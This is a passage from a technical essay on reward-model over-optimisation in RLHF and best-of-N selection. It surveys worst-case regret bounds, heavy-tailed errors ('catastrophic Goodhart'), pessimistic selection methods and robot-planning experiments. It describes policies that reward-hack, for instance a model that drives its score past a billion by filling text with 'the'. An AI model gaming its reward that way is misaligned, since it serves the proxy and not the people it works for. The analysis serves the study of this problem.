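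The reweighting was also much milder than the theory calls for. Extreme weights would let a few comparisons dominate, so Ackermann and colleagues raised each ratio to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of one million into a weight of about 1.01. Their ablations don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the weights and how much from replacing one reward model's errors with another's.

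Even the exact weights give no information about responses that no rater has seen. A more direct test would label new comparisons from the optimised policy, retrain the reward model on them and check whether the fall disappears. Ackermann and colleagues mention collecting new labels but set the idea aside because human judgements are slow and expensive, whereas a gold model can produce labels using only computing time.

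Gao and colleagues derived from their PPO formula that retraining the reward model on fresh data in k equal stages would give an extra gain of β × d × log k, provided that α and β stay the same at every stage and the distances add up. They didn't run the experiment, and they expect the formula to stop holding when the stages become very short.

### One gold model is one state

Choosing a gold model fixes the state of nature, so Gao and colleagues measured how one family of plug-in rules performs in one state.

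These experiments used an existing reward model as the true state, and the gold reward still fell. Nobody had chosen that state to make the rules look bad, so a large maximum regret can't by itself explain the fall.

The gold model is also correct only by definition. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-N answers to a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water, and in the state that this gold model defines, a pothole is a better answer than a sponge. At N = 10 the chosen answer was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. At N = 100 it was a muddled description of a tornado, which scored −0.34, and at N = 30,000 it was a pothole, which scored 0.55.

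Real RLHF has a further source of error, because raters' choices can misrepresent what people want. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves this out. They also note that reward models may resemble one another, so a learned reward could match a gold model more closely than it would a person's preferences. Both limitations suggest that over-optimisation could be worse with human raters.

Manski would ask how the same rule performs across many states. Dominitz and Manski could use a grid because four illness probabilities described each state, but nobody can build a grid of all possible rewards for all possible responses. The nearest equivalent is a list of gold models, each with a stated reason to think it could describe what people want. The list might include reward models fitted to different groups of raters, or several that agree on the rated responses but disagree about much longer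 ones.

The experimenter would run the whole procedure with each gold model, average the regret over several samples of comparisons, and report the largest average and the gold model that produced it. Apart from sampling error, the largest average is a lower bound on maximum regret, because the list of gold models leaves out most feasible states.

Using even two gold models instead of one can change a decision. Suppose a developer chooses only N, and the best-of-N curve has α = 1 with both gold models, but β is 0.25 with gold model A and 0.5 with gold model B. The regret under each gold model is then how far its curve at the chosen N falls below its peak.

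| N | Regret with gold model A | Regret with gold model B | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| 19 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 147 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A developer who tested only gold model A would choose N = 147. Under gold model B, that choice is no better than the reference policy. Minimax regret selects N = 19, which is close to the best choice under both gold models, though not the best under either.

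Of these studies, the one by Ackermann and colleagues is closest to this method. They repeated the summarisation experiment using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, both to label the comparisons and to judge the results.

| Judge | Ordinary PPO | Full method, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gold model, average of three runs | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 57.0% | 70.4% |

The full method does better than PPO with either judge, and its worse result is 13.4 points above PPO's. But converting these win rates into regret would require the best win rate that any policy could achieve with each judge. Ackermann and colleagues chose the gold model for its high ranking on a public benchmark and added GPT-4.1 nano as a more realistic source of feedback. They didn't select the pair to represent different views of what makes a good summary, so the worse result may be far from the worst feasible one.

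Pooling the gold models from separate studies wouldn't fill the gap either, because Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, and Ackermann and colleagues used different policies, prompts and training procedures. A difference between their results therefore can't be attributed to the gold model alone.

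## Best-of-N when only the average error is known

A list of gold models can cover only a handful of states, but we can use algebra to cover infinitely many if a single number defines the state space. In the theory of best-of-N, this is usually the average squared error of the learned reward. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) point out in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that most of this work takes the error as given and does not ask how well anyone could learn the reward from preference data.

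For a single prompt, let r̂(y) be the learned reward of a response y and r(y) its true reward. The state space contains every true reward function for which the root-mean-square gap between r̂ and r over the reference policy's responses is at most e. Such a limit is plausible because raters usually judge responses from the reference policy, so the reward model should be accurate for typical ones. But it allows large errors on rare ones, because a response with probability p can have an error as large as e/√p. If e is 0.1, the error can be as large as 1 for a response that appears once in a hundred draws and 100 for one that appears once in a million.

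Best-of-N is a plug-in rule. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, write that it "simply pretends" that the learned reward is the true one. The loss this can cause depends on e and on how far best-of-N moves from the reference policy.

### How far the learned reward can overstate the truth

Let w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y), the factor by which a policy π makes a response more likely than the reference policy π₀ does. To average something over π's responses, we can average it over the reference policy's responses with w as the weight. Writing E₀ for an average over the reference policy, the amount by which the learned reward overstates π's true reward is therefore

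overstatement = E₀[w × (r̂ − r)]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. It follows that

overstatement ≤ √E₀[w²] × √E₀[(r̂ − r)²] ≤ e × √(1 + χ²)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy. (The last step uses the fact that w averages 1, so the average of w² is 1 + χ².) Like KL divergence, χ² is zero when the two policies are the same, but it grows much faster when a policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

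No smaller bound would hold for every state, because for any policy the state space contains a true reward function that makes the two sides equal. In that state, the error r̂ − r is proportional to w, so the reward model overrates each response in proportion to how much the policy favours it.

For best-of-N we can calculate χ² exactly. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that have a lower learned reward than y. If there are no ties, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. All N draws fall below a given u with probability u^N, so the density of the winning response is N × u^(N−1), which is also its weight w. The average of w² is then

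∫₀¹ N² u^(2N−2) du = N²/(2N − 1)

and the largest possible overstatement is e × N/√(2N − 1), or about e × √(N/2) when N is large. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the matching formula for χ², (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), as an upper bound that also covers learned rewards with ties. Going from N = 100 to N = 1,000 raises the KL divergence from 3.6 to 5.9, but raises χ² from 49 to 499.

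### A guarantee that rises and falls

Suppose that e is 0.1 and that the learned rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a standard normal distribution. The reward model is then very accurate, since the correlation between learned and true rewards across the reference policy's responses is at least 0.995 in every state in the state space.

| N | Average learned reward | Largest overstatement | Guaranteed true reward |
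|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.71 | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 7.07 | −3.22 |

The guarantee must eventually fall as N grows, because the largest overstatement grows like √N, much faster than the average learned reward. The average learned reward is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is at most √(2 log N), a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also uses to analyse best-of-N. In this example the guarantee is highest near N = 100, so a developer using maximin would stop there.

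The last column doesn't show how the true reward changes as N grows, although it looks like Gao and colleagues' curve for the gold reward. Each row uses a different state, the worst one for that N, whereas the true state stays the same when a developer increases N. In the worst state for N = 4, the reward model's errors are spread over much of the upper half of the responses, while in the worst state for N = 10,000, nearly all of the error is in the top few responses in ten thousand.

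### One state and its mirror image

In the worst state for N = 1,000, the reward model overrates a response at rank u by 4.47 × u^999. It overrates a response at the 99th percentile by only 0.0002. A response that beats all but one in a thousand has a learned reward of 3.09 and a true reward of 1.45, while one that beats all but one in ten thousand has a higher learned reward, 3.72, but a true reward of −0.33.

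Averaging this error over the responses that best-of-N chooses gives an overstatement of 4.47 × N/(N + 999). The table also includes the mirror-image state, in which the reward model underrates each response by as much as it overrated that response before.

| N | Learned reward | True reward, worst state for N = 1,000 | True reward, mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.10 | 2.91 |
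| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.00 | 5.48 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | −0.21 | 7.92 |

The first state shows the full pattern of over-optimisation. The true reward peaks near N = 100 and by N = 10,000 is below the reference policy's average of about zero, while the learned reward rises throughout. Beyond about N = 20,000, the true reward would slowly recover, because the error never exceeds 4.47 and the highest learned reward keeps growing. In the mirror-image state, the true reward never falls and is even higher than the learned reward.

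The root-mean-square error is 0.1 in both states. Someone who knows only this number knows that the true reward could fall, but has no reason to expect it to. The calculation gives a cautious developer a reason to stop near N = 100. To predict a fall, we would also need a reason to expect positive errors where the learned reward is high, such as that selection tends to favour scores that are high by chance.

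### If unrated responses could have any reward

The guarantee holds only because the state space limits the average error. Suppose instead that no rater has judged any response to a new prompt, and that the responses' true rewards could be any combination of values between 0 and 1. The learned reward then provides no information about the true rewards.

Every policy then has a worst-case true reward of zero, because all of its responses might be worthless. Worst-case regret doesn't help distinguish between policies either. If there are K possible responses, any policy gives at least one of them a probability of 1/K or less. In the state where that response is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, the policy's regret is at least 1 − 1/K, which is practically 1 because K is enormous.

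Minimax regret selects the policy that picks every possible string of text with equal probability. This is the only policy whose maximum regret is exactly 1 − 1/K, but the difference from other policies is too small to matter. The problem is an extreme version of Stoye's clinical trial, in which nothing in the state space connected one patient to another.

A large maximum regret over an unrestricted state space is no evidence against optimising a learned reward, because the reference policy does equally badly. Anyone who applies Manski's argument to RLHF, or who relies on a guarantee as a developer, therefore has to defend some limit on the reward model's error. In the normal example, doubling e from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower the guarantee at N = 100 from 1.80 to 1.09.

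### Coverage and the choice of N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) give the fullest analysis of best-of-N with a limit on the learned reward's average squared error, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They assume all rewards lie between 0 and a maximum R. A method can draw N responses from the reference policy and look up each one's probability and learned reward, but it never sees the true reward.

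They measure regret against a comparator policy, and their results depend on how well the reference policy covers it. The coverage coefficient C is the average, over the comparator's responses, of the comparator's probability divided by the reference policy's. It equals 1 plus the χ² divergence of the comparator from the reference policy, and a low value means good coverage. If the comparator always gives the same response, C is 4 when the reference policy gives that response with probability 1/4, and a million when the probability is one in a million.

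This regret is narrower than Manski's, which compares a policy with the best one in each state. That best policy might always give an excellent response that the reference policy almost never produces. No method could be sure of finding or recognising that response, so Huang and colleagues ask how much regret is unavoidable at a given level of coverage.

Their first result is that, when C is at least 16, any method has regret of at least ¼ × e × √C in some state, relative to some comparator with a coverage coefficient of at most C. They prove this by tailoring the true reward to the policy that the method produces, so the result is a lower bound on maximum regret. A developer can reduce this bound by making the reward model more accurate or by starting from a reference policy that already gives good responses fairly often.

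For best-of-N, they show that regret is at most a constant times

R × C × log(R/e)/N + e × √N

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough response. The second is the overstatement from the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, with the slightly looser factor √N. A larger N reduces the first term but increases the second, so the developer has to compromise. Ignoring coverage and logarithms, the best N gives a regret of about e^(2/3), while the unavoidable regret is about e. For an error e of 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in general, best-of-N cannot do better than this for any choice of N.

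They use a problem with only three responses to show how a large N can do harm. The version below uses invented numbers that satisfy their conditions for N = 100 and an error of 0.05.

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 74.5% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Excellent | 25.0% | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| Mediocre but overrated | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.5 |

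Best-of-N returns the overrated response whenever it draws it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995^N.

| N | Chance of drawing the overrated response | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about rare exploits in general.

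In this problem the true reward can't fall below 0.5, even though the theorem's lower bound on regret grows like e × √N until it reaches the limit set by R. The bound grows because the problem changes with N, and a larger N is paired with a rarer and worse response. As in the normal example, the bound combines the worst cases of many different states.

### A pessimistic alternative

Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the number of draws from the strength of optimisation. It aims for the policy that maximises the average learned reward minus β times a chi-squared penalty. That policy gives each response a weight of

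w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

relative to the reference policy, where λ is a cutoff that makes the weights average 1. The method draws N responses and uses them to estimate the cutoff. It then goes through a batch of responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

With the usual KL penalty, the weight grows exponentially with the learned reward and can reach exp(R/β), whereas with the chi-squared penalty it grows linearly and stays near or below R/β. If R/β is 20, the two limits are about 485 million and 20. A rare response with a mistakenly high score can therefore gain much less probability under the chi-squared penalty.

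If the developer sets β to about e/√C, the method's regret is at most a constant times e × √C, which matches the unavoidable regret. But the developer rarely knows e or C. For any fixed β, the guarantee stops depending on N once N is large enough, though the true reward can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level. The guarantee fails if the true reward lies outside the state space.

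Huang and colleagues tested both methods on questions with checkable answers, so the true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy, relative to the reference policy, when Mistral-7B answered primary-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
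| GEMMA-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| LLAMA-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Pessimism turned a loss into a small gain with the weakest reward model but reduced accuracy somewhat with the strongest. The comparison is biased towards pessimism, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best β while fixing N at 8,192. When they also tuned N, best-of-N did about as well. They attribute this to tuned best-of-N already being close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

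With GEMMA-RM, LLAMA-RM and ARMO-RM, best-of-8,192 beat the reference policy in every combination of model and task in their tables. They plotted the scores of correct and incorrect answers to one maths problem. Although ARMO-RM makes errors, its highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so with enough draws best-of-N would always answer this problem correctly.

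Sriraman and Block question the squared-error measure used in the earlier paper, which Block co-wrote. Doubling every learned reward changes the squared error but not which response best-of-N picks. And because raters compare responses rather than score them, it isn't clear that a numerical true reward exists. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two responses from the reference policy is better, and they judge a policy by its win rate against the reference policy.

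Under these assumptions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and InferenceTimePessimism's chi-squared rule can be much worse than the best alternative. One reason is that a terrible response counts as only one lost comparison. Changing the state space and the measure of welfare was enough to reverse the ranking of the two methods. Best-of-N can still perform badly if N is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block draw N responses and return a random one from the top 1/M of them, so that M sets the strength of optimisation and N can be as large as desired.

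### Robots that plan against learned preferences

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies simulated robots that search for high learned rewards, as language models can. At each step the planner generates 256 possible action sequences by adding noise to what a policy trained to imitate demonstrations would do. A small reward model fitted to comparisons scores each sequence, and the robot carries out the first action of a weighted average of the sequences. "Harder" search puts more weight on the highest-scoring sequences.

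Their theorem sharpens the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. If the reward model overrates every plan by the same amount, the planner's choice doesn't change, so only the spread of the errors matters. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error across the proposed plans. The guaranteed gain over choosing a plan at random is

learned gain − σ × √χ²

This version also avoids the problem that comparisons can't determine the constant in a reward function.

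By the same inequality, the learned gain is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the scores. If σ is at least as large as that standard deviation, no way of choosing among the plans guarantees a gain, so the planner should not search. If σ is smaller, the weights w = max(0, (score − c)/λ), with λ chosen so that λ × √χ² = σ, give the best guarantee. InferenceTimePessimism uses weights of the same form.

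In the normal example with σ = 0.1, the best gain that any policy can guarantee is about 1.82, and best-of-100 guarantees 1.81. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N therefore guarantees almost as much as the best policy here, and the danger is choosing an N that is far too large.

The experiments measured the true return, which is the total true reward over an episode. The table covers two tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate, with the robot's success rate in brackets. A noisy program generated the synthetic comparisons, and one of the researchers made the human comparisons without knowing which clip had the higher return.

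| Planner | Drawer, 500 synthetic comparisons | Drawer, 300 human comparisons | Plate, 500 synthetic comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no search | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Gentle search | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
| Hard search | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Hard search with the true reward | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |

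Hard search works well with the true reward, so the losses come from the learned one. The reward model fitted to human comparisons did worst on the drawer, although it predicted 97% of held-out comparisons correctly. The researcher couldn't choose between the clips in 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used only the 245 pairs the researcher had been able to judge, also ranked by true return, it never opened the drawer. The planner seems to have needed the close comparisons that the researcher couldn't make.

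Average accuracy was a poor guide in the synthetic case too. The drawer model with 500 comparisons got 88% of held-out pairs right, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the plans the planner was choosing between.

Bakshi and Bose also ran a version of the test that Ackermann and colleagues set aside. They kept the total at 500 comparisons but took half from the planner's own episodes. Hard search then scored 834 instead of 504 on the drawer. This is fairly direct evidence that missing comparisons caused much of the loss, though it rests on ten runs.

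Best-of-N action selection had the same weakness. With 500 comparisons, choosing the best of 16 noisy actions scored 530 on the drawer task, while taking one noisy action at random scored 755. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a random noisy action at every N tested. On a window-opening task, hard search with a learned reward helped at every number of comparisons tested.

In a test of the theorem, the planner received the true value of σ in 2,042 situations. The worst-case-optimal rule never did worse than choosing a plan at random. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but in its worst situation in each setting it lost 1.6 to 8.0 standard deviations of true return. A robot passes through many situations in one episode, so even a rare loss of that size can ruin the attempt.

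σ would not be known on a real robot, so Bakshi and Bose estimated it by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and checking how often the reward model agreed. When they ranked the pairs by true return, the planner succeeded in all 50 runs in each of the table's three settings, with average returns of 840, 852 and 959. In the setting with human comparisons, it succeeded by not searching. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked the 100 pairs instead, the planner relied too heavily on the reward model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. That person had called about 70% of the pairs ties, and correcting for them raised this to 10 of 10.

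## Random errors with thin and heavy tails

A developer can learn little from the worst state about what will probably happen. A rival account treats the reward model's errors as random draws and averages over them, which amounts to putting probabilities on the states. It can therefore predict how the true reward will change in a typical run.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment even if each estimate is right on average. An option is more likely to rank first if its error is positive, so the chosen option's estimate is usually too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

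Suppose there are three options and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is 0.85 too high on average. If their true values lie 1 apart, the best option wins 73% of the time, and the winner's estimate is still 0.54 too high. (The original paper had 0.22 for the second case, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put right.)

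For best-of-N, suppose the true rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a standard normal distribution, and the learned reward adds an independent standard normal error to each.

| N | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The gap between the score and the true reward grows from 1.09 to 2.29, but the true reward also more than doubles. So selection for lucky errors explains why an optimised policy's true reward falls short of its score, but not why the true reward falls with more optimisation.

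### Errors with heavy tails

The result depends on how rare large errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Normal distributions have thin tails, while power laws and the lognormal distribution have heavy ones.

Suppose half of all responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The table gives the chance that a response with a given score is good, for three kinds of independent error, each with a variance of 1. The Laplace distribution has an exponential tail, and the Student t distribution (here with three degrees of freedom) has a heavy one.

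| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | >99.9% | 80% | 60% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 80% | 51% |

A good response needs an error of 9 to score 10, and a bad one needs an error of 10. Under the normal distribution, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so a response that scores 10 is almost certainly good. Under the Student t distribution, it is only 1.5 times as likely, so the score is weak evidence of quality. A response that scores 2 is then more likely to be good than one that scores 10.

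*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same three patterns hold for best-of-N whenever true rewards are bounded and errors are independent of them. As N grows, the true reward approaches its maximum with normal errors and levels off with Laplace errors. With heavy-tailed errors it returns to the reference policy's average, so if it exceeds that average at any N, it must eventually fall.

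The true reward can keep rising until N is very large before it falls. In their simulations, which went up to N = 512, it always rose and then fell when the errors had a Student t distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at N = 512, although the theorem implies that it will eventually fall.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) earlier proved a similar result for true rewards with no upper limit. They studied responses that score above a threshold as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and the true reward a sufficiently thinner one, the average true reward of these responses returns to the overall average. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, the average true reward grows without limit. Both theorems assume that error and true reward are independent.

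They also simulated best-of-N with the true reward varying twice as much as the error. In five of the six settings with lognormal or Student t errors, the true reward peaked around N = 100 to 1,000 and then declined. So a few huge errors can spoil a learned reward that mostly reflects true quality.

### What a KL penalty can do

If errors are independent of the true reward and have thin tails, the best policy under a KL penalty gets the same average true reward as it would with a perfect reward model and the same τ. This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r̂/τ). When the learned reward r̂ is the true reward r plus an error x, this factor splits into exp(r/τ) × exp(x/τ). Because x is independent of r, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of r. It only moves the policy further from the reference policy. In the example with two standard normals, the average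 true reward is 1/τ and the KL divergence is 1/τ², twice what it would be without error.

Heavy tails remove this protection. Suppose one response in t³ has a learned reward above t, so one in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives those responses 1% of its probability raises the average learned reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead gives 0.01% to responses above 100,000, the gain is the same and the divergence is 0.002. With an exponential tail, policies with the same thresholds and probabilities would each gain about 10, at a divergence of about 10.

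Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for any heavy-tailed reward, and that it carries over to language models. Some policy achieves an arbitrarily large reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward has a thin tail, a policy that close to the reference policy can hardly improve it. The policy then gets an enormous score but no more true reward than before training. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

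Like a worst-case argument, these theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the learned reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true reward could grow too. They also note that the problem cannot arise if the learned reward is bounded.

Two experiments deliberately used heavy-tailed errors. In one, Kwa and colleagues trained a small language model with PPO on a reward that included a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". They adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. The learned reward passed a billion, and the model's answers filled with "the".

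Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, raised the absolute value of each learned reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy. The transformation preserves the ranking of responses, so best-of-N would have chosen the same ones with or without it. But the eighth power turns a score of 3 into 6,561, while the weight on the KL penalty stayed at 1. Some of the collapse may therefore come from much stronger optimisation.

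Their remedy replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalise large increases in a response's probability more heavily. At order 2, it leads to weights of the same form as InferenceTimePessimism's. Higher orders gave a steadier relation between learned and gold reward. The theorem limits only the rise in learned reward, so it doesn't guarantee any true reward.

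### Real reward models and dependent errors

Scores from real reward models don't seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution. A smaller reward model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens had a similar distribution, though Starling's scores on such strings were harder to classify.

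Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as approximately thin-tailed on ordinary prompts.

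These measurements are of the scores, not the errors, but thin-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors unlikely. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the errors depended on the true reward. They concede that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too.

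Dependence can do harm even if errors are normal and average zero at every level of true reward. In an example from the same paper, true rewards are standard normal, and only responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have any error, with a standard deviation of 2. Responses scoring above 1 have an average true reward of about 0.74, but for those scoring above 4 it is about 0.32, because nearly all of them are ordinary responses with large errors. (The paper says that the average goes to zero as the threshold rises. It actually recovers towards 1, because an ordinary response with a higher true reward needs a smaller error to pass.)

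Gui and colleagues prove a general version for bounded rewards. If errors are normal but their variance depends on the true reward, then as N grows, best-of-N selects responses with the true reward at which the variance is largest. If that reward is low, heavy optimisation is worse than picking a response at random. In one simulation where this happened, the learned reward still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

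In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) shows the same thing in a model with a KL penalty. He writes the learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the probability that a response is acceptable and s is a spurious feature that raters happened to reward. His example has three possible responses and α = 0.6.

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Learned reward |
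|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The learned reward looks useful under the reference policy because it separates the two common responses correctly and C is rare, but C has the highest score. Gans calculates the average acceptability without optimisation and in the limit as τ approaches zero. The values in between follow from the formula for the best policy.

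| τ | Probability of C | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Optimisation first replaces B with A, which raises acceptability, and then replaces A with C, which lowers it. The decline happens because the least acceptable response has the most of the spurious feature. Tails play no part, because every reward lies between 0 and 1. If s were independent of q, the exponential factor would split as before and acceptability would rise throughout. Gans chose the numbers to produce this pattern, so the example shows how acceptability can fall but not how often it does.

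Gui and colleagues provide some evidence on how often this happens. They tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using public sets of 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, responses scored in the top eighth were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all on a programming task. With one of these models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the start, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

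One of those three was Starling-7B, apparently the reward model whose scores looked thin-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. More generally, the spread of the top scores was a worse-than-chance predictor of where a limit on N would improve accuracy. The share of correct answers among the top scores and ordinary ranking accuracy both predicted this very well. A limit's effect depends on whether high scores go to good responses, which we can't tell from the scores alone.

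This is a reason to be cautious about methods that use only scores. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the tail of the learned rewards for each prompt and choose responses more cautiously when it is heavy. They report better results than fixed rules on maths, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum, so their results don't test the theory of heavy-tailed errors.

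### Shrinking the scores

The remedy in *The Optimizer's Curse* is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods before choosing. If true rewards are normal with mean m and variance v, and errors are normal with variance e², the expected true reward of a response with score r̂ is

m + (r̂ − m) × v/(v + e²)

In the example with two standard normals, this halves every score. The best-of-1,000 winner then has an average adjusted score of 2.29, equal to its average true reward. This removes the disappointment without changing the choice, because halving the scores doesn't change their order.

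Shrinkage changes the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. If v = 1, a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 1.6, so the second response wins. Shrinkage also changes the choice when errors have heavy tails. Someone who knew the Student t column was right would prefer a score of 2 to a score of 10.

All of this depends on the prior, the distribution the analyst assumes for the true rewards. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on Meta's online experiments, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian results are sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so after selection. The 2026 paper of the same title allows a heavy-tailed prior for the true effects. Extreme estimates then shrink less, because exceptional true effects are more plausible, whereas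 heavy-tailed errors make extreme estimates shrink more.

Analysts can estimate a prior from the options themselves, using a hierarchical model. Smith and Winkler took this approach, according to a 2026 blog post also called *The optimizer’s curse*. It works well for online experiments because each result comes with a standard error, but a reward model usually gives only a score. If scores have a variance of 2, the true rewards might contribute 1 and the errors 1, or they might contribute 1.8 and 0.2. A score of 4 has an expected true reward of 2.0 in the first case and 3.6 in the second. More scores from the same model can't show which split is right, so this is a problem of partial identification.

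### Average errors and worst-case errors

The two accounts can lead to very different advice from the same information. In the example with two standard normals, the root-mean-square error is 1. The last column below shows the worst-case bound on overstatement calculated from that value, without assuming that errors are normal or independent.

| N | Average true reward, independent normal errors | Guaranteed true reward |
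|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| 100 | 1.77 | −3.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −17.78 |

A developer using maximin would stop at N = 6, while a developer who trusted the averages would continue past 1,000, limited only by the compute needed to draw responses. If the errors are independent and normal, the maximin developer gives up more than half of the available gain. But if the errors resemble those in Gans's example, the developer who trusted the averages may do worse than the reference policy.

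The averaging account has the advantage of making predictions that an experiment can contradict, such as a steady rise when the errors are independent and normal. Manski's account makes no such predictions, but it only requires the developer to specify bounds on the errors, not how often each kind occurs.

A developer can learn little about the top of the distribution from data on ordinary responses. Suppose two reward models differ only on the top one in 10,000 responses. Gui and colleagues' bound implies that the models' best-of-32 results can differ by at most 0.3% of the range of true rewards. At N = 10,000, the limit is 63%. A developer who has tested only small values of N could therefore fit an error distribution that matches every result and still predicts the wrong outcome at large N.

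## Three proofs that learning a reward and then optimising it can fail

The two accounts so far assume either a bound on the learned reward's errors or a distribution over them. The three theorems in this section start instead from the data a developer uses to fit the reward. They describe complete problems in which fitting a reward and then optimising it leads to a bad choice, each for a different reason.

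### One comparison that decides everything

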